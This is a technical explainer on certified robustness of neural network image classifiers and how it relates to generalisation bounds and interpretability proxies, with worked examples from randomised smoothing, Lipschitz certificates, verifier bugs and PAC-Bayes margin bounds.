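# Certified robustness, generalisation and interpretability in neural networks: how far each supports the others

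## What do certified robustness, generalisation and interpretability mean?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, scores each of several classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. The network has certified robustness at an input if someone has proved that no small change to that input can alter the prediction. It generalises if it predicts well on data not used in its training. It is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand how it reaches its outputs.

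*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern with robustness to the early 2010s, when groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently found that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input could make a trained classifier err. Szegedy's group called these altered inputs adversarial examples and offered a first explanation, that the layers of a network can together stretch a tiny difference between two inputs into a large difference between their scores. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

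Whether certified robustness, generalisation and interpretability improve together depends a good deal on what is measured, because each term covers several quantities that can change in different directions. One reason to expect them to improve together is that a network whose scores hardly change when its input changes slightly seems to be a simpler function, and a simpler function might do better on new data and be easier to understand.

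### Robust, certified and correct

A classifier is robust at an input x, within radius ε, if it assigns the same class to every input whose distance from x is less than ε. The usual distances are the Euclidean distance (ℓ2) and the largest change to any single feature (ℓ∞), and a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which one is used. For example, shifting every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 but a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

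A certificate is a computed proof that a network's prediction stays the same for every input change up to a stated size, called the certified radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at that radius. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a certifier proves that 640 of the predictions are stable at radius 0.5, but 40 of those 640 are wrong. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs classified correctly, is 90%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 60%, because the 40 stable but wrong predictions do not count.

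Those 40 images matter because the word "certified" is easy to misread. If a network confidently classifies a dog as a wolf, a certificate at that image proves only that the network will predict "wolf" throughout the neighbourhood. Brau and colleagues point out that to certify correctness, the system would need access to the true label at the moment of prediction, and no current method comes close to that. In certification, labels are used only to compute certified accuracy on a test set.

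Robustness and certifiability are also logically independent, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. A network trained on heavily altered copies of its data may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, since a short formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if its inputs lie close to that boundary, the certificates are correct but cover only tiny changes to the input.

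Empirical robustness is resistance to the attacks that someone has tried, without proof that other attacks would fail. The standard way to obtain it is adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training inputs and the network learns from the altered versions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences. Adversarial training is vulnerable because its attack may miss the worst input in the neighbourhood. It therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises a provable upper bound.

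Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK* that attacks overestimate robustness and verification underestimates it. On one network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified 95.74% of the 10,000 test predictions as stable at Euclidean radius 0.3. Their attacks failed on about 97.5%, so the true share of stable predictions lies between the two figures. The gap is this narrow only for small networks trained with certification in mind. For a large network trained in the ordinary way, the certified share may be close to zero even when the share that withstands attack is fairly high.

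### The Lipschitz certificate

The cheapest certificate needs two numbers. One is the margin M, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. (For a wrong prediction the same argument works with the predicted class in place of the correct one.) The other is the Lipschitz constant L of the function from inputs to scores, with Euclidean distance on both sides. Then:

1. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L × d.
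2. The lead of the top class over a rival shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the rival's score rises by equal amounts. If the scores move by a total distance s, each of the two can change by s/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 × s.
3. The lead after the change is therefore at least M − √2 × L × d, which stays positive as long as d is smaller than M / (L√2).

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5 / 1.414 = 0.354. At that distance, in the worst case, the top score falls by 0.25 and the rival's rises by 0.25, so the two scores tie.

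The margin alone does not measure robustness. Multiplying every score by ten makes both the margin and L ten times larger, so the radius does not change. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

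Finding L is the harder part. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that the Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound for the whole network. This bound is usually very loose. Ten layers with constant 2 each give 1,024, and the margin of 0.5 then gives a radius of about 0.0003. Researchers therefore mostly constrain L by design, for instance by forcing each layer to have constant 1, and then train for large margins. A certifier can also bound how fast the difference between two classes' scores can change, separately for each pair. Tobler and colleagues do this, and the result is never looser than applying the general factor of √2 to the same layer bounds.

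The method is hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind language models, because the standard attention layers at their core have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older family of image classifiers.

### Certificates by majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the question of what the network's Lipschitz constant is. Take any base classifier f, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, and return the class that f chooses most often. This majority vote is a new classifier, g. Let pA be the probability that f returns the winning class under noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the prediction of g cannot change within Euclidean radius

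(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a fraction p of the area lies. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

For two classes, the proof is based on the worst f consistent with the observed vote. Of all classifiers that give the winning class probability at least pA around x, this is the one that gives it the lowest probability after the input moves by δ. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability for the winning class drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move, and stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With the numbers above, this limit is again 0.64. Because this classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote alone.

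Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds with high probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, which took 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their smoothed classifier reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3.0 the best figures were 12% and 44%. The certificate covers only g, so f may be as fragile as before, and an explanation of how f works describes a different function from the one with the guarantee.

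Smoothing is also a Lipschitz constraint, but it limits the slope by averaging over noise, whereas other methods build the limit into the layers. Passing the smoothed probability of a class through Φ⁻¹ gives a score with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The difference between two such scores can therefore change at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the lead by that rate gives the radius, which in the example is 2.56 / 4 = 0.64. Brau and colleagues derive Cohen's formula this way.

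### Boxes and exhaustive search

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a box of inputs in which each feature may vary by up to ε. It passes the box through the network layer by layer to obtain lower and upper bounds on every class score. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others, the prediction is certified. The boxes take little computation but tend to be too large, since they also contain outputs that no input in the original box produces. When IBP fails to certify a prediction, the network may therefore be fragile, or the bounds may be too loose.

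Complete verification removes that ambiguity, because if it ends without a proof, an adversarial example exists. Li and colleagues describe the task as finding the smallest margin anywhere in the neighbourhood and checking that it is positive. The common method is branch and bound, in which a program computes a quick bound and, if that is inconclusive, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It can split on whether a given unit is switched on or off, for example, so thirty undecided units can mean over a billion cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that complete verification would prove.

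### Errors in certifiers

All of these are theorems, and a program has to implement them. Tobler and colleagues wrote a Lipschitz certifier and verified its code with Dafny, a proof-checking tool. They also examined the software that Klas Leino and colleagues had published with their training method for "globally robust" networks, and found that an adversary could exploit it. They took an MNIST network with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. The network still computed essentially the same function, but a small constant that the older program used to avoid division by zero was now much larger than the halved weights, so the program calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too low. It reported certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius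 for 8,682 of the test points that the program had declared robust.

Underestimating L is unsafe because L is in the denominator, so the radius comes out too large. If L is estimated at half its true value, the margin of 0.5 from the earlier example gives a radius of 0.707 instead of 0.354. Power iteration, the standard estimation procedure, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early always underestimates L. The verified program uses a different procedure that approaches the true value from above.

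It is unclear from the headline number alone how much this undermines published results. On networks trained in good faith, the verified program's certified accuracy was only 0.01 percentage points lower than the older program's on MNIST and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10. The failures came from weights or inputs chosen to cause them. The verified program also has a gap, because its proof assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, while real networks round their results.

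The problem is not limited to one piece of software. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, hidden so that common attacks would miss them, and ran existing verifiers on them. Any claimed proof on such an instance had to be false. They found bugs in three well-known tools, Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The last two took first and second place in the field's annual competition in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but when tools disagree, the organisers ask for a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go undetected if nobody finds one.

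### Three quantities called generalisation

People use "generalisation" for at least three quantities, all of which assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data:

- Clean accuracy on new data, the plain success rate.
- The generalisation gap, which is the error on new data minus the error on the training data.
- The robust generalisation gap, the same difference when each input may be altered in the worst way within a radius. An input counts as an error here if any point in its neighbourhood is misclassified.

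A smaller gap sounds like better generalisation, and it can go with a worse network. Two invented networks make the point:

| | Error on training data | Error on new data | Generalisation gap | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1% | 9% | 8 points | 91% |
| Network B | 24% | 27% | 3 points | 73% |

Network B has less than half the gap of network A but makes three times as many mistakes. A classifier that gives every input the same class has a gap of about zero and is useless. Many theorems bound the gap, so one must add the training error to get a bound on the error, and a constraint that makes the network smoother may well raise the training error.

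The robust gap can be large even when the ordinary gap is small. For example, a network might have a robust error of 5% on its training data and 45% on new data, a robust gap of 40 points, with an ordinary gap of only 8. The robust gap is also hard to measure, because both robust errors are worst cases that usually can't be computed exactly. An attack can understate the two errors by different amounts, making the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose the true robust errors are 20% on the training data and 50% on new data. An attack that finds all the failures on the training data but only four fifths of those on new data gives a gap of 20 points instead of the true 30.

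### Stand-ins for interpretability

Interpretability is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on a person's understanding, which nobody has a formula for. Researchers measure proxies instead, four of which matter for the connection with robustness.

**Readable input gradients.** The input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to each input feature. Drawn as an image, it is a saliency map, which shows the pixels where a slight change would move the score most. For many networks the map looks like noise. For some it traces the outline of the object, and researchers call these gradients perceptually aligned. Input gradients are closely linked to robustness, at least in theory, because the Lipschitz constant of a single score is the greatest length its gradient reaches anywhere, as Luo and colleagues set out. But a limit on the gradient's length does not determine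 its pattern, so a short gradient can be as noisy as a long one. A map that looks sensible to a person may also leave out most of how the network arrived at the score.

**Fidelity of simple local explanations.** Researchers fit a simple model, often linear, to the network's behaviour near an input and measure how closely the two agree. If a change to the input lowers the network's score from 2.0 to 1.4 and the simple model predicted 1.5, the error is 0.1. High fidelity means that the simple model summarises the network's outputs well near that input. It may still assign weights to thousands of pixels, more than anyone can take in, and it does not describe the network's internal computation.

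A **guaranteed sufficient explanation** is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction while the other features vary within a stated range. Unlike a saliency map, it comes with a proof, as a robustness certificate does. The proof shows only that the set is sufficient. A set of 700 pixels out of 784 can meet the definition and explain almost nothing, so the size of the set matters as much as the guarantee.

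The **degree of superposition** is how much the features in a layer overlap. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions, but the features then overlap, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Less overlap should make it easier to say what each part of the network represents, although even a feature that doesn't overlap with others may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

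## Does a certificate at the training points limit error on new data?

A certificate at a training image covers every image within its radius, including images outside the training set. If training images were dense enough that nearly every new image fell within the certified radius of a training image with the same label, error on new data could hardly exceed training error. A theorem makes this argument rigorous, but real training sets fall short of the required density by an enormous factor.

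### Xu and Mannor's bound

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, start by dividing the space of all possible examples (inputs with their labels) into K cells, and they fix this partition before seeing the training data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε(S))-robust if, whenever a training example from the set S and any other possible example lie in the same cell, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most ε(S). Take the loss to be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. With n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

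|error on new data − training error| ≤ ε(S) + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

The proof has three steps:

1. Write the error on new data as a sum over cells, in which each term is the error rate inside the cell times the probability that a new example lands there.
2. Replace each probability with the share of training examples that actually landed in the cell. The new sum differs from the training error only through differences in loss within cells, and robustness limits those to ε(S).
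3. Bound the cost of that replacement, which is at most the sum over all cells of the difference between share and probability. For this sum to reach λ, some group of cells must have received at least λ/2 more than its fair share. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives any one group a chance of at most exp(−nλ²/2) of doing so. There are 2ᴷ groups, so the total chance is at most 2ᴷ exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem.

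Because of the 2ᴷ, n has to grow in proportion to the number of cells. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cells, the square root is 0.167, so the gap is at most ε(S) plus about 17 percentage points. Beyond roughly 36,000 cells, the square root exceeds 1. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is then vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

### Why "weak robustness" is something else

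Xu and Mannor also prove that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust, and they conclude that robustness is "an essential property needed for a learning algorithm to work". This does not imply that a network that does well on new data must resist small input changes, which is what robustness means in work on adversarial examples.

An algorithm is weakly robust if, as n grows, nearly every batch of n new examples has an average loss at most negligibly above the training loss. The average loss over a large batch tends to be close to the expected loss, again by Hoeffding's inequality, so this condition is very nearly the definition of generalisation. It does not involve a radius, distances between examples or altered inputs.

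An artificial example shows that perfect generalisation does not require certified robustness. In it, inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a two-class classifier is right at every irrational number and wrong at every rational one. Each draw is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no errors on its training data or on new data, and it is weakly robust. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every input, so the classifier has no certified radius above zero anywhere.

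### From certificates to cells

Certificates can show that a network meets the stronger definition, which uses a partition. Suppose every cell is no wider than the certified radius and contains examples of only one label. If a training image in a cell has a certificate, the network makes the same prediction throughout that cell. Since the label is also the same, so is the loss. If every training image has a certificate, ε(S) is therefore zero. This holds even for a training image that the network misclassifies, because the network then misclassifies the whole cell and the mistake already counts in the training error. Xu and Mannor give this construction for classifiers whose training inputs all lie at least a fixed distance from the decision boundary.

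In practice, some training images have no certificate, and each one adds its full share to the bound. If only 60% of the training images have certificates, the bound on the gap grows by 40 percentage points, which would make it nearly useless whatever the number of cells. The certified radius, and with it the right cell width, is also known only after training. A version of the theorem that holds for all K at once handles this and raises the bound only slightly, from 0.167 to 0.169 in the example with 1,000 cells.

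The argument fails because there are too many cells. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features, and a common radius in the maximum norm is 8/255 of the brightness range. Cells of that width divide each feature into about 32 intervals, which gives 32³⁰⁷² cells, or about 10⁴⁶²⁴. (Separating the ten labels multiplies this by ten, which does not affect the conclusion.) With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the square root in Xu and Mannor's bound is about 10²³¹⁰.

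A larger radius would not help much. Cutting each feature into just two halves still gives about 10⁹²⁵ cells.

The bound remains too large to be useful even if the partition covers only photographs, which fill a tiny part of this space because most combinations of pixel values look like static. Suppose, generously, that the images lie on a surface with only ten dimensions and that 32 intervals along each are enough to cover it. There are then 32¹⁰ cells, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and the square root is still about 177,000. A bound below 1 would take more than 10¹⁵ images. With 50,000 images and 32 intervals per dimension, the bound is below 1 only up to three dimensions, and at three it still allows a gap of 95 percentage points. Someone would also have to know the surface in advance, because the partition may not depend on the training data.

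### Counting only the occupied cells

For the worst possible distribution of data, nobody can remove the factor √K. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, get around this by letting the bound depend on where the training examples happen to fall. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one of them. For the same 0–1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ:

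error on new data ≤ training error + ε(S) + (√2 + 1) × √(T ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n

T replaces K, which now appears only inside a logarithm. The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of all cells add up to one. The combined probability of the empty cells therefore equals the amount by which the occupied cells' share of the training points exceeds their combined probability, and one can bound this excess without looking at the empty cells.

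For CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.05, the terms that come from sampling (everything except the training error and ε(S)) are as follows:

| | Xu and Mannor | Kawaguchi and colleagues, every image in its own cell | Kawaguchi and colleagues, all images in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 features | about 10²³¹⁰ | about 21,550 | 1.54 |
| Ten dimensions | about 177,000 | about 92 | 0.07 |

The improvement is vast, but the bound is still vacuous in this example. Two images share a cell only if none of their colour values differs by more than about 3% of the range, so it is reasonable to assume that nearly every image, apart from near-duplicates, has a cell to itself. T is then about equal to n, so the two cancel, and more images would not help if each landed in a new cell. With all 3,072 features, the logarithm of K alone is large enough to make the bound vacuous, even if every image fell into the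 same cell. With ten dimensions, the sampling terms drop below 1 only if the 50,000 images occupy 138 cells or fewer, an average of more than 360 nearly identical images per cell.

Kawaguchi and colleagues report that T is far smaller than K on CIFAR-10 and other real datasets, using cells 0.1 wide. But T can never be larger than n, so with 10³⁰⁷² cells that result was certain in advance. A useful bound needs T to be small compared with n. They also achieve this, by grouping images according to their position along three random directions. This gives 100 cells, fewer than 30 of them occupied by some 60,000 images, and the sampling terms fall to about 0.16. But two images can agree along three random directions and differ in almost everything else. A certificate at 8/255 covers only a small part of such a cell, so it no longer makes ε(S) zero. Widening the cells therefore reduces T but increases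 ε(S).

*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* illustrates the other side of this trade-off. Than, Phan and Vu (2024) computed the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues for 20 publicly available ImageNet networks, using 10,000 cells for about 1.28 million training images. The bound was between 1.34 and 1.53, so it was vacuous for every network. The training error plus ε(S) exceeded 1 even without the sampling terms, because ε(S) is a maximum over all occupied cells. A single cell in which the network gets one training image right and another wrong is enough to raise ε(S) to 1.

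Than and colleagues then replaced the single maximum with a separate worst case for each cell, weighted by how many training images the cell holds, but this hardly changed the result. Averaging the differences in loss within each cell brought the bound below 1, to between 0.55 and 0.92, and another version based on the average loss in each cell gave 0.44 to 0.63. The true error rates were about 0.16 to 0.30. Unlike a certificate, however, an average doesn't bound the worst case. Estimating these averages also required 50,000 labelled images that the networks had not trained on, and anyone who has such images can measure the error directly.

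### Certifying a held-out test set

That direct route works for certificates as well. Fix the trained network, take 10,000 test images that played no part in training it, and measure certified accuracy on them. Each image counts as either 1 or 0, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between this measurement and the certified accuracy on all future images from the same source:

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) = 0.0136

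With 95% confidence, certified accuracy measured on the test images is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value, so a measured 60% implies at least 58.6% on new images. The formula does not depend on the number of cells, the dimension or any measure of the network's complexity, such as the weight norms and margins used in other bounds. It can leave these out because the test images had no influence on the network. The training images did influence it, and every bound on the generalisation gap has to account for that.

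The certificate is still important here because it lets one count the images on which the network is proven correct even in the worst case. With attacks alone, the result would hold only for the attacks used. Certifying the training images too would show how much the certified share drops from training data to new data, but the guarantee for new data doesn't depend on that comparison.

A smaller margin of error requires more images, which takes more computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image for randomised smoothing, so 10,000 images would take almost 13 days on the same hardware. With 500 images, the margin of error grows to 6.1 points. Randomised smoothing also has a 0.1% chance of error at each image, which is small enough to ignore compared with that margin.

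The calculation fails if future images come from a different source. Certified accuracy measured on sharp daytime photographs may not hold for photographs taken in fog, which usually changes an image by far more than any certified radius. Xu and Mannor conjectured, but did not prove, that a version of their bound would still hold under a small shift in the data if it included an extra term for the size of the shift.

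If someone certifies 100 networks on the same 10,000 test images and reports the best, part of that network's lead may be luck. If all 100 networks were fixed beforehand, widening the margin of error from 1.4 to 2.0 points covers all of them at once. But researchers usually design the next network after seeing how the last one scored, and this correction doesn't cover that. The wider margin is therefore less reliable when a whole field has shared a test set for years, though it is hard to say from theory alone how much less.

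### Certificates that hold on average

Some recent work replaces the guarantee for each input with a marginal guarantee, which holds only on average. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use one to avoid most of the computation that randomised smoothing requires. Their method approves a prediction if its class score on a single noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the slow certifier on a few hundred held-out images, which need no labels. A false approval occurs when an attacker has flipped a prediction and the method still approves it. This can happen only for images without a certificate, so they choose the lowest threshold that approves such images rarely enough.

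The method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of future inputs are falsely approved, whatever changes an attacker makes within the radius. The share of false approvals allowed on the held-out images must be smaller than α, because those images are clean and future ones may have been altered. For α = 5%, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a Euclidean radius of 0.14, the allowed share is 2.7%. At radius 0.75 it is 0.08%, which is less than one image in 500, so a calibration set of 500 images is too small to support any threshold.

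On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full randomised smoothing correctly classified and certified 56.1% of images, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The lower-compute version correctly classified and approved 48.5%, using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. At radius 0.5 the difference was larger, 47.6% against 28.0%.

This guarantee is much weaker than a certificate. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the method approves 56% of them, nearly 9% of its approvals could be false. The share can be higher for a rare class or a particular group of images. The guarantee also averages over the choice of held-out images, so an unlucky set can push the rate of false approvals above α. In one experiment with a vision transformer, the measured rate was 5.8%. As with the held-out test set, the guarantee assumes that future clean inputs come from the same source, although Zargarbashi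 and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent unlabelled inputs when the source changes. The calibration images must also be excluded from training, because the network may behave differently on its training data than on other data.

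## Do smoother networks with larger margins generalise better?

One possible explanation for why some networks generalise better than others is the ratio of a network's margins to its Lipschitz constant, which also sets the certified radius. In ordinary training, networks with a higher ratio tend to do better on new data. But researchers have built networks with high ratios that perform no better than chance on new data, and the theorems that link the ratio to error on new data are too loose to give useful numbers.

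### Why the ratio appears in both places

A certificate covers small changes to the input, while many generalisation bounds depend on the effect of small changes to the weights. If slightly changing a network's weights doesn't alter its predictions on the training data, an approximate description of the weights is enough to reproduce those predictions. There are far fewer approximate descriptions than exact ones, which limits how many meaningfully different networks training could have produced, and so how well it could fit the data by chance.

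A network's layers stretch a change to the weights in much the same way as a change to the input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. The spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so it is the layer's Lipschitz constant and limits the effect of a change to the input. If W changes by U, the output moves by at most ‖U‖ times the length of x. Later layers then stretch the result further, whichever change caused it. The prediction stays the same as long as the final change in the scores is small compared with the margin. The tolerable change therefore grows with the margin and shrinks as the product of the layers' spectral norms grows. That product is the usual upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

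### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this idea into a theorem. Take a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, and n independent training examples whose inputs have length at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every network of this kind and every γ above zero:

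error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( B × R / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. R is the spectral complexity,

R = (∏ ‖Wᵢ‖) × (∑ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where the product and the sum run over the layers. To compute the (2,1)-norm, written ‖·‖₂,₁, take the Euclidean length of each unit's list of incoming weights and add these lengths over all the units in the layer. Mᵢ is a reference matrix that someone must choose before seeing the data. Zero is the simplest choice. The identity matrix suits residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

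If a training example has margin γ, the product of spectral norms gives it a certified radius r of at least γ / (√2 × ∏‖Wᵢ‖). Substituting this value of r turns the factor B × ∏‖Wᵢ‖ / γ into B / (√2 × r), so doubling the certified radius relative to the length of the inputs halves the main term of the bound, provided that the sum over layers stays the same.

Xu and Mannor divided up the space of inputs, whereas Bartlett and colleagues cover the set of possible networks. They choose a finite set of matrices for each layer, dense enough that every allowed matrix has a close neighbour in the set. Replacing a layer's matrix with its neighbour adds a small error, which each later layer stretches by at most its spectral norm. They measure the complexity of the whole class of networks by how many combinations of these matrices are needed to keep the final error small compared with the margin. This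 number does not grow exponentially with the number of pixels, unlike the number of cells in Xu and Mannor's proof.

### PAC-Bayes

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proves a similar bound more simply. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual form of guarantee in learning theory. PAC-Bayes theorems apply to networks drawn at random from a distribution rather than to a single network.

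Before seeing any data, fix a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior. It need not be a good guess. After training, choose a second distribution Q, for example the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average error of Q on new data ≤ average training error of Q + 2√( 2(KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how much the training data moved the distribution. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 1,000, the square-root term is 0.40, or 40 percentage points.

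A wide cloud is cheap because σ² is in the denominator, but too much noise ruins the predictions. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore look for the widest cloud that the margins can absorb:

1. They show that if at least half of the noise draws move every score by less than γ/4 at every input, the theorem carries over to the single trained network. Its training error now counts every example with margin at most γ as a mistake, and the last term becomes 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1)). The argument goes from the trained network to its noisy neighbours and back, and each step can change the difference between two scores by up to γ/2.
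2. They bound the effect of weight noise. If the noise adds a matrix Uᵢ to each layer, and each Uᵢ is small compared with Wᵢ, the scores move by at most e × B × ∏‖Wᵢ‖ × ∑(‖Uᵢ‖ / ‖Wᵢ‖), where e is about 2.718.
3. They choose the largest σ that keeps this movement below γ/4. This σ is proportional to the margin and, for layers with equal spectral norms, inversely proportional to the product of all but one of those norms.
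4. With a prior centred on zero, the divergence is the sum of all the squared weights divided by 2σ². Because the prior may not depend on the trained network, they prepare a grid of priors with different σ in advance and pay a small price for having several.

For D layers with at most h units each, the bound is

error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + O( √( (B² D² h ln(Dh) × ∏‖Wᵢ‖² × ∑(‖Wᵢ‖F² / ‖Wᵢ‖²) + ln(Dn/δ)) / (γ² n) ) ).

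The Frobenius norm ‖W‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is strictly better than their own.

### A very robust network with a useless bound

Suppose a network has ten layers of width 1,000, each an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. Each layer has a spectral norm of 1, so the product of the norms is also 1. Suppose also that the inputs have length 1 and that each of the 50,000 training examples has a margin of 1, which is about the largest such a network can have. The Lipschitz certificate then gives every training example a radius of 0.71, so an attacker would have to change an input by almost three quarters of its length.

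The PAC-Bayes bound for this network, with constants ignored, is

√( 10² × 1,000 × ln(10,000) × 10,000 / 50,000 ) ≈ 430.

The bound is therefore vacuous. With the constants from the proof, it is about 55,000. Even without them, it would take over nine billion examples to bring the bound below 1.

The factor of 10,000 comes from the ratio ‖W‖F² / ‖W‖², which lies between 1 and 1,000 for a matrix of width 1,000. Only orthogonal matrices and their multiples reach 1,000. The ratio is small when a layer stretches a few directions and flattens the rest. But there is reason to avoid such layers in a certified network, since flattening directions can also shrink the margins. Even if the ratio were 1 in every layer, the bound would be about 14.

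The bound is so large because the proof allows noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.00002 in each weight, while a typical weight in this network is about 0.03. Ten million weights therefore have to be specified to within less than a tenth of a percent, which brings the divergence to about 9 × 10¹². The bound would fall below 1 only if the divergence were below about 3,100.

Without logarithms or constants, the Neyshabur and Bartlett bounds are both 141 here. A much older bound, based on the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class of networks can label in every possible way), gives about 45 without using margins or norms. PAC-Bayes bounds need not be this loose. Neyshabur and colleagues note that Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had obtained non-vacuous bounds by computing them numerically for particular trained networks, instead of deriving a general formula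 from the norms.

### One bound for error and certified radius

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, combined PAC-Bayes with randomised smoothing. Their majority-vote classifier adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to both the weights and the input. The weight noise provides the distribution over weights that PAC-Bayes requires, and the input noise provides the robustness certificate.

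The argument follows Neyshabur's, but the scores now have to withstand both kinds of noise at once, so each may move by only γ/8. This determines the largest permitted σ, and σ determines the bound on the error. For the certificate, Jin and colleagues compare the distribution of noisy copies of the original input with that of an altered input. With pA and pB again standing for the vote shares of the winning class and the runner-up, the prediction cannot change within Euclidean radius

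σ × √( −2 ln(1 − (√pA − √pB)²) ).

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.51, compared with 0.64 from Cohen and colleagues' formula. Smaller spectral norms allow a larger σ, which lowers the error bound and increases the radius. This holds only if everything else stays equal, but the margin often shrinks along with the weights.

Under the joint theorem, the error bound still holds when an attacker changes each input within its certified radius. This follows from the definition of a certificate. But the radius differs from input to input, and a correct prediction with an almost tied vote counts as a success even though its radius is close to zero. The theorem therefore does not bound certified accuracy at any chosen radius. It also assumes two classes and a fully connected ReLU network.

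Jin and colleagues do not calculate the bound for any network. For the ten-layer example, with 3,072 input features, their formula permits a σ of about 0.000004. With a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius is also about 0.000004, compared with 0.71 from the Lipschitz certificate. Using the constants from the proof, the sampling term is about 340,000, so the bound is too large to be informative.

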